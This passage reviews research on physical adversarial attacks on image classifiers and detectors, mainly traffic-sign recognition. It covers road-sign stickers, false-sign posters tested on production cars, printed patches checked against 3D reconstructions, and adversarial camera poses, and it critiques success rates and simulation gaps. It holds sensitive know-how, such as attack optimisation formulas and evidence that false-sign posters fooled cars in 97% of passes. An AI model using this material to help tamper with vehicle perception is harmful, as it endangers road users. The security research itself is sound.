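This showed that such patterns can exist. It also suggests that indoor tests predict outdoor results poorly, even though both use real cameras and real objects. Indoors, the poster appeared to work equally well against YOLO v2, the detector it was optimised for, and Faster R-CNN, which was not used in the optimisation. Outdoors, it kept 85% of its indoor success rate against YOLO v2 but only 47% against Faster R-CNN.

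### Fine-tuning a sticker while the classifier stays the same

In *Region-Wise Attack*, Luo and Xu (2019) use "fine-tuning" to mean adjusting a sticker until it works under more conditions, not training a model further. Their main target was a classifier of German road signs with 98.8% accuracy. Its parameters never changed, so the experiment tests the robustness of the attack, not of the classifier.

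The attack needs no access to those parameters. It sends images to the classifier, reads the probabilities it returns, and looks for a small region to cover with a plain colour. When any wrong label will do, the attack starts with a region as large as the whole image and repeatedly halves it. At each step it tries the left, right, top and bottom halves and two diagonal pairs of quarters, then keeps whichever gives the correct label the lowest probability. Six halvings reduce the region to one sixty-fourth of the image, or about 1.6%, the limit that Luo and Xu set in their digital tests. To obtain one particular wrong label, the attack instead grows a few small patches.

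A region chosen on the basis of a single photograph may only work for that photograph. Luo and Xu therefore collect a set $X$ of photographs of the sign from different angles and distances and in different light, and add synthetic versions with changed contrast or rotation. The program then keeps the region with the lowest average:

$$r_{i+1}=\underset{r_i\in R}{\arg\min}\;\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} f_{\text{true}}(x+r_i)$$

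$R$ is the set of candidate regions at step $i$, $|X|$ is the number of photographs, and $f_{\text{true}}(x+r_i)$ is the probability of the correct label when the region $r_i$ covers part of photograph $x$. For an attack with a chosen label, the program instead keeps the region that gives that label the highest average probability.

In the following made-up example, $X$ contains three photographs and the program compares three candidates. The figures are probabilities of the correct label, so lower is better for the attacker.

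| Region covered | From the front | From an angle | In dim light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left half | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bottom half | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

If the program used only the front photograph, it would choose the left half, even though the classifier still reads the sign correctly in the other two photographs. Averaging over all three rules out the left half. But the average favors the bottom half, which fails in dim light, over the top half, which keeps the correct label's score at 0.30 or less in every photograph. A plain average gives no extra weight to a view in which the sticker fails, unlike the average of logarithms that Athalye and colleagues used.

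Luo and Xu also adjust the patch's position, because nobody can put a sticker exactly where the computer placed it. The program shifts the patch by a few pixels in each of eight directions and keeps the position where the patch fools the classifier in the largest share of the images.

To test the result, they took 100 photographs of each of three signs and altered every photograph in software at ten strengths, which gave 1,000 test images per sign and type of change. For the 50 speed-limit sign, the attack succeeded at these rates:

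| Simulated change and goal | Sticker before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blur, chosen wrong label | 63.0% | 87.3% |
| Blur, any wrong label | 82.6% | 95.3% |
| Contrast, chosen wrong label | 63.4% | 87.7% |
| Contrast, any wrong label | 82.2% | 95.4% |

The figures for the "straight drive" and "no entry" signs were nearly the same. Luo and Xu summarise the improvement as about 15% for any wrong label and about 36% for a chosen one. These are relative gains, not percentage points. The rise from 82.6% to 95.3% is 12.7 points, or 15% of 82.6. For a chosen label, the gains are about 24 points on each sign, or 37–39% of the starting rates, slightly more than the paper's 36%.

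Several details limit what can be concluded from these tests about real conditions. The synthetic changes in $X$ included contrast, so the contrast test mostly repeats what the sticker had already been adjusted for. The paper describes the blur as "added noise" with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.1. If those values are in pixels, the blur would hardly alter the picture. For the same sign and goal, the rates under blur and contrast differ by at most 0.6 points, which would make sense if neither change did much and most of the failures came from the photographs themselves. It is also unclear whether Luo and Xu photographed the sign with the sticker on it or added the sticker to the 100 photographs in software.

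The clearly physical evidence is a small grid of photographs of one sign. Luo and Xu put stickers on a 50 speed-limit sign to make the classifier read it as "straight drive", then photographed it at various distances and angles, measured from the position of the original photograph. The sticker without fine-tuning worked in most of the pictures but failed when the camera had moved by 1 metre and 15 degrees. The fine-tuned sticker worked in all of them. A difference of one failure is not enough to estimate a success rate. The fine-tuned sticker also combined two adjustments, varied photographs and better placement, so the grid cannot show which one made the difference. A camera shift of 1 metre is also small compared with the 5-to-40-foot range in the earlier stop-sign test.

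*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses the same stickers to compare ordinary sign classifiers with versions trained with the help of larger models that handle both images and text. For the physical test, the researchers put two paper bars made with RP2 on a real 35 mph sign, covering about 19% of it, and photographed it from 0.76, 2.03, 2.92 and 4.58 m. Four ordinary classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the specially trained versions did so in 12 of 16.

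Unlike Luo and Xu's results, these concern a model's robustness, and they come from real photographs. But the 16 cases are four photographs, each tested on four networks, so they are far from independent. The researchers also optimised the bars against fixed models other than the ones they tested, and they leave adaptive attacks to future work.

### Four production cars

The sign recognition system in a production car uses a secret model and does more than label single frames. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four such cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from top-selling brands in the US. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector (RP2 and the later SIB and FTE), because the original code was not public. They optimised each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, hoping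 that the patterns would also work on the unknown models in the cars.

The researchers tested the cars on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They drove each car towards the sign from about 50 m away at 5 mph, and counted the attack as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Two of the cars display stop signs and three display speed limits, which makes five functions to attack. The researchers optimised each of three attacks separately on two detectors, which gave 30 combinations, and ran each combination three times.

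| Car | Sign | Combinations that hid the sign | Does the car store a sign it has detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Every car displayed the clean signs on every run. Two combinations hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all three runs and the other 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. In the papers that introduced the three attacks, patterns optimised on one model worked on other models 51.6% of the time on average. The overall rate on the cars is clearly low, but three runs are few for judging any single combination, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight.

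Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory for signs was a major reason. To check, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 responded every time as if the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking software keeps track of an object across frames for about three seconds at most, but these systems stored the sign with its location and cleared it only when the car had passed.

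This makes a sign much harder to hide. Suppose an attack hides the sign in every frame from the near half of the approach but in none from the far half. Its average success rate per frame is 50%, but the attack always fails because the car detects the sign in the far half, stores it and displays it. If the pattern is instead meant to make a nonexistent sign appear, one false detection is enough for the car to store it, so an attack with the same 50% rate always succeeds.

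Wang and colleagues put this into two formulas:

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n}\qquad\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{\,m/n}$$

They divide the approach into $n$ stretches, and $f_i$ is the share of frames in stretch $i$ in which the attack works. The car has $m$ chances to store a sign, where $m$ is the length of the approach divided by the distance the car travels while storing one. With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, a hiding attack works 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%.

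They then filmed printed attacks on stop signs outdoors, from 0 to 30 m, and scored the frames with the detectors that each attack was made for. RP2 hid the sign in these shares of frames:

| 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41.8% | 10.0% | 23.8% | 65.4% | 99.9% | 100% | 56.8% |

The pattern was nearly perfect beyond 20 m and weak between 5 and 15 m. At 25 mph a car covers about 11 m per second. If it needs a full second to store a sign, it has 2.7 chances to do so over the 30 m, and the formula gives a success rate of about 10%. If it needs only a quarter of a second, the rate is close to zero. Wang and colleagues averaged over three speeds and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second, which gave 6.6%. By the same calculation, SIB fell from 87.1% to 45.1% and FTE from 47.5% to 5.2%.

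These corrected rates are rough. They depend heavily on the true storage time, which could be anything up to one second, the shortest display the researchers tried. Multiplying the success rates for each stretch also assumes that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next. On a real approach, the same print in the same light probably does well or badly throughout, in which case the product understates how often a hiding attack works.

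Wang and colleagues' other measurements help to separate the possible causes of the low rate on the cars. When they tested the printed stop signs on six detectors not used to optimise the attacks, the three attacks hid the sign in an average of 39.1% of outdoor frames. A fair amount of the effect therefore survived the combination of printing, sunlight, distance and a change of model. Applying the memory formula to the 39.1% gives a predicted rate of 12.6%. On the real cars, only 2 of 30 combinations worked, but 18 of the 30 involved speed-limit signs. Both successes were among the 12 stop-sign combinations, a rate of 17%, which is close to the predicted 12.6%.

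Memory explains the results for individual cars less well. Car 1 resisted all six attacks even though it was the only car that did not store signs, so memory can't have protected it. Car 2 did store signs, yet it was the only car that any attack fooled. Car 1's model may have differed more from the two open detectors, or the scoring may have been strict, since even a brief display of the stop sign could count as a failed attack. The researchers call memory "one potential major factor" and say that finding the other causes will take further work.

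Other parts of a driving system can have a similar effect. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier tests in which attacks that made more than 70% of detections fail did not affect a complete system with tracking, planning and control.

If the formulas are right, appearing attacks should do much better on production cars than hiding attacks. Wang and colleagues calculated a corrected rate of 12.4% for the version of SIB that hides a stop sign and 64.2% for the version that makes one appear, both against detectors that the attack was not optimised for.

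In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested appearing attacks on real cars. They used an image generator to design 60 cm posters that look like graffiti or a logo but that a detector misidentifies as a road sign. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the attack images showed a real sign, compared with 90% for pictures of real signs.

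They report both a simulated and a real rate for seven detectors, which few of these studies do. In the simulation, they pasted the design onto 1,000 photographs without a stop sign, shrinking it to as little as 0.4 of its original size and rotating it by up to 15 degrees. For the real test, they filmed the poster head-on from 30 m down to 0 on a sunny day. The table gives the share of images or frames in which the detector reported a stop sign.

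| Detector | Simulated | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v5 (used to design the poster) | 82% | 92% |
| YOLO v3 | 93% | 94% |
| YOLO v4 | 79% | 64% |
| YOLO v11 | 84% | 81% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Mask R-CNN | 100% | 98% |
| DETR | 42% | 99% |

For six of the seven detectors, the simulated rate came within 15 points of the real one, although the simulation involved only pasting, shrinking and rotating. But DETR looked the safest of the seven in simulation and was one of the easiest to fool on real video, which is a reason not to rely on the simulation. The two tests also covered different conditions, which may explain part of each gap. For example, YOLO v4 reported a stop sign in every frame within 10 m but in only 17% of frames from 25 to 30 m, where the poster may have been smaller than any in the simulation.

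Ma and colleagues also tested YOLO v5 outdoors, varying the light, camera angle and distance. The speed-limit poster worked in at least 96% of frames in sun, under cloud and at night. The stop-sign poster's success rate fell from 85.4% in sun to 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. By the memory formula, even the night-time rate would be enough to work against a car that stores signs, because with five chances at 47.8% each, at least one would succeed 96% of the time.

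They then drove two production cars past posters for a 5 km/h limit and a "children crossing" sign, ten times for each arrangement, with the poster either in front of the car or off to the side. They moved each car away between runs to clear its memory. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of the passes.

The contrast with the 6.67% for hiding attacks fits the memory explanation, but the posters also differed from the earlier stickers in size, design and method, and the cars may have differed too. The 97% also doesn't show that the simulation predicted each frame well, because an attack succeeds if it causes one false detection anywhere on the approach. Wang and colleagues point out that a defence against hidden signs has to work only once on the way to the sign, while a defence against false signs has to work every time.

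## Printed patches in seven real scenes: does a simulated view predict the photograph?

Most of the experiments above used simulation to design an attack. Yuan and Zhang built AdvScene to test the simulation itself. In each of seven scenes, they photographed a printed patch from many positions, simulated the same views in two ways, and compared how often the photographs and each set of simulated images fooled a classifier.

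### How the test works

Yuan and Zhang first photographed each scene without a patch from many positions and turned the photographs into a 3D reconstruction. They used Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft-edged coloured blobs, each with its own position, size, orientation and opacity. Software can draw the blobs from any camera position, including those where nobody took a photograph.

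They then chose one picture of each scene, which they call the anchor view, and optimised a separate patch for it with EOT. Each patch covered 20% of the object by default and was meant to make a Vision Transformer, a common type of image classifier, give one particular wrong label. Every view used in the optimisation was an altered version of that scene's anchor view.

The hard part is fixing a flat pattern to a surface in the reconstruction when only one picture shows it. Many arrangements of blobs look right from the anchor view, including some where the patch floats in front of the object and looks wrong as soon as the camera moves. The method therefore keeps the blobs that already form the object's surface in place and changes only their colour and opacity. To reproduce the patch's fine detail, it adds many new blobs on a plane fitted to the front of the object and limits how far they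 can drift. It also compares the result with clean views from other positions and penalises any change outside the area where the patch should appear.

Next, the researchers printed the patch, attached it to the real object and photographed it from various distances and angles. They estimated the camera position for each photograph and rendered the reconstruction from that position. They did this for three road signs (stop, slow and speed limit), a binder, an envelope, a book and a laptop, with an average of about 305 images per scene.

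For comparison, they also tried the usual shortcut of warping the flat patch to match the camera angle and pasting it onto the image. The images were renderings of the same clean reconstruction, so the two simulations shared a patch and a background and differed only in how the patch was added to the scene.

### Errors that cancel

The table shows the share of images to which the classifier gave the attacker's label. The error in brackets is the simulated rate minus the rate in photographs, in percentage points.

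| Distance | Angle | Photographs | Patch pasted in | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.57% | 50.02% (−12.55) | 58.55% (−4.02) |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% (+27.44) | 31.71% (+1.49) |
| Under 1 m | over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% (+59.66) | 0.00% (−0.19) |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.71% | 44.47% (−16.24) | 63.74% (+3.03) |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% (−1.77) | 53.40% (+4.44) |
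| 1–3 m | over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% (−11.29) | 61.63% (−5.26) |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.70% | 13.89% (−10.81) | 42.17% (+17.47) |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% (−11.91) | 34.79% (+14.55) |
| All | all | 45.26% | 51.72% (+6.46) | 45.96% (+0.70) |

Yuan and Zhang score each simulation by its agreement with the photographs, which is 100% minus the difference between the two success rates. Pasting gave a success rate 6.46 points too high overall, so it scores 93.54%. The reconstruction's rate was 0.70 points too high, so it scores 99.30%.

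Pasting scored 93.54%, although it overestimated the patch's success rate by 27 and 60 points in two groups and underestimated it by 2 to 16 points in the other six. Combining the groups lets these errors cancel. Suppose a test contained only close views, 500 from 0–15° and 100 from beyond 45°. At the rates in the table, the printed patch would work in 313 of the 600 photographs and the pasted patch in 310 of the 600 simulated views. The agreement would be 99.5%, although pasting's estimate would be too low by 13 points for the frontal views and too high by 60 for the oblique ones. The mean absolute error across the eight groups, weighted equally, is 19 points for pasting and 6 for the reconstruction.

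Yuan and Zhang attribute the 60-point error to the frontal appearance of pasted patches. That is probably part of the reason, but the printed patches sometimes worked at oblique angles too. At 1–3 m and beyond 45 degrees, they worked in 66.89% of photographs, the highest rate in the table. The table pools seven objects, and the close photographs may mostly show the book or the envelope, while the more distant ones show the road signs. In that case, one or two objects could account for the 0.19%.

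Beyond 3 m, the reconstruction overestimated the success rate. It predicted 42.17% for frontal views and 34.79% for moderately oblique ones, but the rates in photographs were 24.70% and 20.24%. Both predictions are about 1.7 times the real rate, and pasting was more accurate at this distance. Yuan and Zhang suspect that errors in the reconstruction and in the estimated camera position matter more when the object covers few pixels. A real camera also adds blur and noise, which may wipe out a small pattern that survives in a clean rendering. The overall error is only 0.70 points partly because most of the photographs were taken from closer up. Given the errors in the other groups, photographs from beyond 3 m can have made up at most about 30% of the total.

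### Matching rates and matching images

The agreement score compares two success rates, so it doesn't show whether the patch worked in the same views. Success rates of 45.26% in photographs and 45.96% in renderings are consistent with outcomes matching in anywhere from 9% to 99% of matched pairs. In the close, oblique group, however, the patch failed in every rendering and nearly every photograph, so the outcomes must match in 99.81% of pairs.

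Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) compared outcomes image by image in *3DB*, though without a patch. They used 3D models of a real room and its objects to find scenes that an ordinary classifier labelled correctly and others it labelled incorrectly. For each object, they picked five renderings of each kind. They then arranged the real object in the real room to match each rendering, using a phone app to help line up the camera, and photographed it.

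The classifier was right on both images or wrong on both in 85% of cases. Half the renderings had a correct label by design, so a simulation with no predictive value would have scored about 50%. Agreement was higher for a bowl, a mug and a sandal than for a metal hammer and a drill, which suggests that reflections caused some of the mismatches. The 85% is lower than AdvScene's 99.30%, but it comes from a much harder test.

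### Which simulated changes keep a patch working

After checking the reconstruction at short range, Yuan and Zhang used it to study what makes a patch work over a wide range of views. All the results in this part come from renderings. They reconstructed 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects recorded from many sides, and optimised a patch for one view of each. They then varied nine camera settings one at a time, including distance, angle and zoom. Each setting had 91 values, and each value had three slightly different versions, giving 2,457 renderings per scene.

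Most patches worked best near the anchor view and lost their effect as the camera moved away. Rolling the camera mattered least because it turns the picture without changing how much of the patch is visible. Larger patches were more effective at their best distance but failed in the same kinds of views as small ones.

Yuan and Zhang optimised patches at four strengths to measure how much EOT contributed. The table lists some of the changes the program applied to the anchor view.

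| Strength of EOT | Altered views per step | Rotation | Change of size | Range of working views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | none | almost none |
| Weak | 4 | up to 5° | 0.95 to 1.05 | slightly wider |
| Strong | 8 | up to 20° | 0.7 to 1.25 | much wider |
| Very strong | 16 | up to 30° | 0.6 to 1.4 | about the same as strong |

The results suggest that the simulated changes have to be about as large as those the patch will undergo in real scenes, and that larger changes add little benefit. But the stronger settings also used more views per step, and averaging over more views could help even if the ranges stayed the same.

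They then tested the parts of EOT separately. Geometric changes (cropping, perspective, rotation, shifting and resizing) gave nearly the full benefit when the viewing angle varied. Patches optimised only with blur, noise and JPEG compression, or only with reduced resolution and coarser colour values, had almost no effect in most views. When distance varied, the full combination worked over a wider range than geometry alone, so the other components did help.

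Blur and noise may still matter in real capture despite these results. The renderings varied camera position and zoom but did not simulate a poor camera, so preparing a patch for one could help little in this test. In the experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, blur, noise and compression undid most of the fragile attacks. Similarly, the penalty for unprintable colours made almost no difference in AdvScene's renderings, but nobody printed these patches, so printing could not distort their colours.

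When Yuan and Zhang optimised a patch for an object in one scene, such as a book, and put it on other books in other scenes, its success rate dropped almost to the rate without a patch. They had used EOT to prepare the patch only for different views of the original book in its original room. An attacker who cannot photograph the target in advance would need a more general pattern.

### Signs seen from a moving car

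Yuan and Zhang reconstructed 28 scenes with traffic signs from the Waymo dataset, which was recorded by cameras mounted on cars, and tried to hide the signs from two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. The attack gain fell faster than with the everyday objects, and often more in one direction than in the other. A roadside sign already faces slightly away from the car in the anchor view, so moving the camera one way makes the sign more oblique, while moving it the other way makes it more frontal. The two detectors also failed in different views of the same scenes, so one successful picture is little evidence of how long a sign would stay hidden as a car approaches.

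The driving test has the least support from real photographs of any part of the study. The printed patches were meant to make a classifier output a chosen wrong label, while the driving test tried to hide signs from detectors. Cars usually see road signs from well beyond 3 m, where the reconstruction overestimated the patch's effect. The driving results give distance only as a multiple of the distance in the anchor view, so readers can't tell which results fall within the range Yuan and Zhang checked.

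*Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) reports that vision models behaved differently on real and rendered driving images even without an attack. The scenes were rendered with neural radiance fields, an alternative to Gaussian splatting. Image quality fell quickly as the simulated car moved away from the position where the real car had recorded the scene, and the difference in model behavior was larger when the images were poorer. Attack gain removes errors that also occur without a patch, but it cannot correct for a patch that the reconstruction renders badly.

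### Printed patches photographed by volunteers

Real photographs avoid rendering errors. For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) gave printed patches to 20 volunteers, who photographed them with their phones in public places, indoors and outdoors. They took 1,011 photographs of 60 patches, each meant to make a detector report an object that wasn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase. The researchers had optimised the patches with EOT for the detectors Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet. The simulated conditions included every rotation within the image and a wide range of sizes, but no oblique views.

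The same patches succeeded much more often when they were pasted into ordinary photographs. Faster R-CNN reported the attacker's object in 50% of the pasted images but only 17% of the photographs of printed patches. Printing and photography may not explain the whole gap, because the patches also differed in size. The patch covered less than a tenth of the image in about 94% of the photographs of printed patches, compared with about a third of the pasted images.

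The table shows the rates that pasting would have predicted for the mix of patch sizes in the photographs, calculated from the separate rates Braunegg and colleagues published for small, medium and large patches. It covers patches tested on the detector they were made for.

| Detector | Pasted, original sizes | Pasted, same mix of sizes as the photographs | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 9% | 17% |
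| SSD | 23% | 6% | 6% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 8% | 3% |

Most of the apparent loss disappears after correcting for patch size. The correction is rough, since there are only three size groups and the typical photographed patch covered 2% of the image, less than any of the pasted ones. If any false object counts as a success, a clear drop remains, from about 80% to 43% for Faster R-CNN. Some of that drop may come from the backgrounds, because the researchers pasted the patches into pictures full of real objects, and detecting one of these near the patch could have counted as a success.

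APRICOT shows how printed patches perform when people photograph them however they like. It can't show how moving the camera a metre to the left would change the result for a given patch in a given place, and it has no matching photographs without the patch. It also provides very little evidence about oblique views, because annotators, who judged the angle by eye, put only 15 photographs beyond 45 degrees, the range where pasting was least accurate in AdvScene.

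A simulation can also rank two patch designs in the wrong order. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tried to hide cars from an overhead detector with a patch either on the roof or on the ground around the car. In simulation, the ground patch lowered the detector's score by 86% on average and the roof patch by 73%. In real footage of parked cars in direct sun, taken from about 40 m up, the roof patch worked better. It lowered the score by 75% and 71% in two sets of frames, compared with 57% and 25% for the ground patch. Woo and Lee think that a ground patch depends on its exact position relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

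The other test was too small to show whether there was a gap. For *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from above. None of the 21 attacks within the simulated range of heights succeeded, compared with 12.1% in simulation. But if the real success rate were also 12.1%, all 21 attacks would fail about 7% of the time. The researchers conclude only that the real rate is probably below 13.3%, a range that includes the simulated rate.

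### Real signs with simulated patches

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, kept the real photographs and simulated only the patch. They took 14,651 road signs from street photographs around the world and worked out, for each sign, how a patch on it would look. Four points on the sign's outline give the perspective. Lighting follows a simple formula:

new brightness = α × patch brightness + β

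Here β is the brightness of the sign's darker parts in the photograph, and α is the difference in brightness between its lighter and darker parts. If the darker parts are 0.2 and the lighter parts are 0.5, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, then β is 0.2 and α is 0.3. A white patch pixel becomes 0.5 and a black one becomes 0.2. Without this step, the pasted patch would have more than three times as much contrast.

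To check the method, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 real signs in four places, with and without a printed patch, and drew the patch onto the clean photographs for comparison. A perspective transform placed the patch's corners more accurately than shifting and resizing alone. This check covered the patch's position and colours, but not whether a detector made the same mistakes on both pictures, which AdvScene's test measured.

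They also ran a simpler type of test, common in earlier work, with a computer-drawn sign turned by up to 15 degrees on a random background. The table gives the attack success rates for a patch 10 inches (25 cm) square. The last two columns are for detectors they had adversarially trained on simulated patches.

| Detector | Drawn signs | Real signs | Drawn signs, trained detector | Real signs, trained detector |
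|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 43.9% | 5.1% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 73.4% | 12.7% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 22.6% | 0.1% |

The drawn signs made the attack look about twice as effective against ordinary detectors. They also poorly predicted which kinds of sign were easiest to attack. But in AdvScene, pasting underestimated the patch's effect in six of the eight groups, so a crude simulation doesn't always exaggerate an attack.

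Lighting accounts for much of the difference in REAP. Removing the lighting step lowered YOLOF's average precision under attack by another 17 points, while replacing perspective with shifting and resizing lowered it by only 1. For Faster R-CNN, the figures were 14 and 3. Geometry mattered most in AdvScene, but the two studies varied different things. In REAP, Hingun and colleagues changed how they drew a finished patch on signs, most of which probably faced the camera fairly directly, and even the simple version had the right size and position. In AdvScene, Yuan and Zhang moved the camera and did not change the lighting. In a simulation that varied both, Shrestha and colleagues found that the camera's angle and height mattered more than the time of day. Their attack succeeded in 28.9% of cases within 10 degrees of straight down and never beyond 60 degrees, while its success rate varied only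 between 10.8% and 17.4% from morning to evening.

The last two columns of the table concern the defence. Hingun and colleagues optimised the attacks against the trained detectors, and on real signs the training still removed most of the attack's effect. On drawn signs the same training looks much weaker, especially for YOLOF. Making a separate patch for each photograph, which no real attacker could do, raised the success rates to 16.0% for Faster R-CNN, 28.2% for YOLOF and 2.7% for DINO. Hingun and colleagues found the trained detectors' resistance surprising enough to call for more research before anyone relies on it. All of these rates come from patches that software drew onto photographs, so they don't show how the trained detectors would perform against printed patches.

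## Training classifiers on the worst camera positions

A classifier can fail on an unaltered object just because the camera is in an unusual position. One remedy is to find the camera positions that cause errors and train on them. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tried an early version of this in *Strike (with) a Pose*. It worked very well on the objects in the training set but barely at all on others.

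Alcorn and colleagues used 3D models of 30 objects, one for each of 30 ImageNet categories, such as a school bus, a park bench and a traffic light. Inception v3 labelled 83% of renderings correctly when the objects were upright and fairly close. When the objects were rendered at random angles, distances and positions in the frame, its accuracy for the median object was 3%.

Distance mattered about as much as angle. The researchers took poses the classifier got right and changed one setting at a time to random values. The table gives the median share of the new poses that the classifier got wrong.

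| Setting changed | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Pitch | 83% |
| Roll | 81% |
| Distance | 81% |
| Yaw | 69% |
| Vertical position | 49% |
| Sideways position | 42% |

The training experiment trained AlexNet, an older classifier, on the ordinary ImageNet images plus renderings of misclassified poses. It then tested the classifier on random poses of the same 30 objects and of seven new objects from the same categories.

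| Objects | Error before training | Error after training |
|---|---|---|
| 30 training objects | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Seven new objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |

Accuracy rose by 93 points on the training objects and by 11 on the new ones, so about a ninth of the gain carried over from one set of 3D models to another. Neither test used real photographs. Because the training set had only one object per category, AlexNet may have learned what one particular bus looks like from below and little about buses in general. Alcorn and colleagues thought many more 3D objects might help.

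They also compared their renderings with photographs. In 56 matched pairs, Inception v3 gave the photograph and the rendering the same label 71% of the time. They then collected 150 photographs that Inception v3 got wrong and posed the 3D models to match. Where the photograph showed an unusual view, Inception v3 also got 98.3% of the renderings wrong, but this is weak evidence of agreement because it got about 97% of random poses wrong anyway. Where the photograph looked like a typical ImageNet picture, Inception v3 got about 45% of the renderings right, so those 3D models were easier to recognise than the real objects.

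### Searching a reconstruction for bad views

A bought 3D model rarely matches a particular real object, so a bad view of the model may not be a bad view of anything a person can photograph. In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) instead searched for bad views of 3D reconstructions, which people can build from photographs of a real object. They used neural radiance fields, in which a small neural network takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To compute a pixel's colour, the program samples points along the line of sight through that pixel and adds up their colours, giving little weight to points hidden behind dense material.

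Dong and colleagues search over the six numbers, written together as $v$, that describe a camera's position and orientation. The camera can go all the way round the object, move through 140 degrees between high and low views, and tilt by up to 30 degrees either way. It starts 4 units from the object and can shift by at most 1 unit along any axis. The range of viewpoints is therefore much wider than the range of scales, as in the turtle experiment.

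ViewFool looks for a whole distribution of bad camera positions, $p(v)$, by making this expression as large as possible:

$$\max_{p(v)}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p(v)}\big[L(f(R(v)),\,y)\big]+\lambda\,H(p(v))\Big\}$$

$R(v)$ is the image rendered from position $v$, $f$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss. The first term is the average loss over positions drawn from the distribution. $H$ is the entropy, which is larger when the distribution is more spread out, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the entropy.

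Without the entropy term, the best solution would put all the probability on the single worst position. The term widens the distribution as long as doing so lowers the average loss only slightly. Doubling the spread in one of the six numbers raises $H$ by about 0.69. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the value used in the main experiments, this improves the objective if the average loss falls by less than 0.007. In practice, the standard deviation of the angle around the object was 4.6 degrees without the term and 21.6 degrees with it.

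Searching for a distribution of bad camera positions is useful when nobody can place the camera exactly. Suppose an object has a narrow bad region, where the loss is 5.0 but drops to almost nothing if the camera moves by 2 degrees, and a wide one, where the loss is 4.5 anywhere within 20 degrees. A search for the single worst position would return the narrow region, and a photographer who missed it by 5 degrees would get a correct label. A search for a spread-out distribution would return the wide region instead. Dong and colleagues tested this in software by shifting the camera at random by up to 10% of each setting's range, which is up to 36 degrees around the object. The positions they found with the entropy term caused errors more reliably than those found without it.

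They also expected the distribution to help with flaws in the reconstruction. A smudge in one rendering may fool a classifier by itself, but such flaws are unlikely to fool it across a wide range of views.

The search draws 50 camera positions from the current distribution, renders them, and shifts the distribution towards the positions with the highest loss. It does this 100 times, so one search takes about 5,000 renderings. It uses sampling because calculating how each pixel depends on the camera position would take more than 300 GB of graphics memory for one small image.

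### "Real" images and phone videos

Dong and colleagues first tested ViewFool on 100 synthetic objects from BlenderKit, an online library of 3D models. They built a reconstruction of each model, found its worst camera position, and rendered both the reconstruction and the original model from there. Their results table labels the renders of the original models "Real", although no camera was involved. The table below gives the share of objects that the classifier got wrong.

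| Classifier | Entropy term | Reconstruction | Original 3D model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 96% | 87% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 98% | 91% |
| ViT-B/16 | No | 91% | 77% |
| ViT-B/16 | Yes | 92% | 88% |

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which builds up its answer from small neighbouring areas of the image. ViT-B/16 is a Vision Transformer, the type of classifier that the printed patches in AdvScene targeted. For both, the difference in failure rate between the reconstructions and the original models was smaller with the entropy term. With that term, ResNet-50 failed on 98% of the reconstructions and 91% of the original models, so reconstruction errors account for about 7 points. This difference does not measure the effects of lenses, sensors or room lighting.

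The entropy term did not always narrow the gap. When the camera could shift but not rotate, ResNet-50 failed on 67% of the reconstructions and 46% of the original models with the term, a gap of 21 percentage points. Without it, the failure rates were 60% and 44%, a gap of 16 points.

Even from random camera positions, ResNet-50 misclassified about 54% of renderings, compared with 19% of the images used to build the reconstructions. Nine other networks that played no part in the search misclassified between 60% and 90% of the views it chose for ResNet-50.

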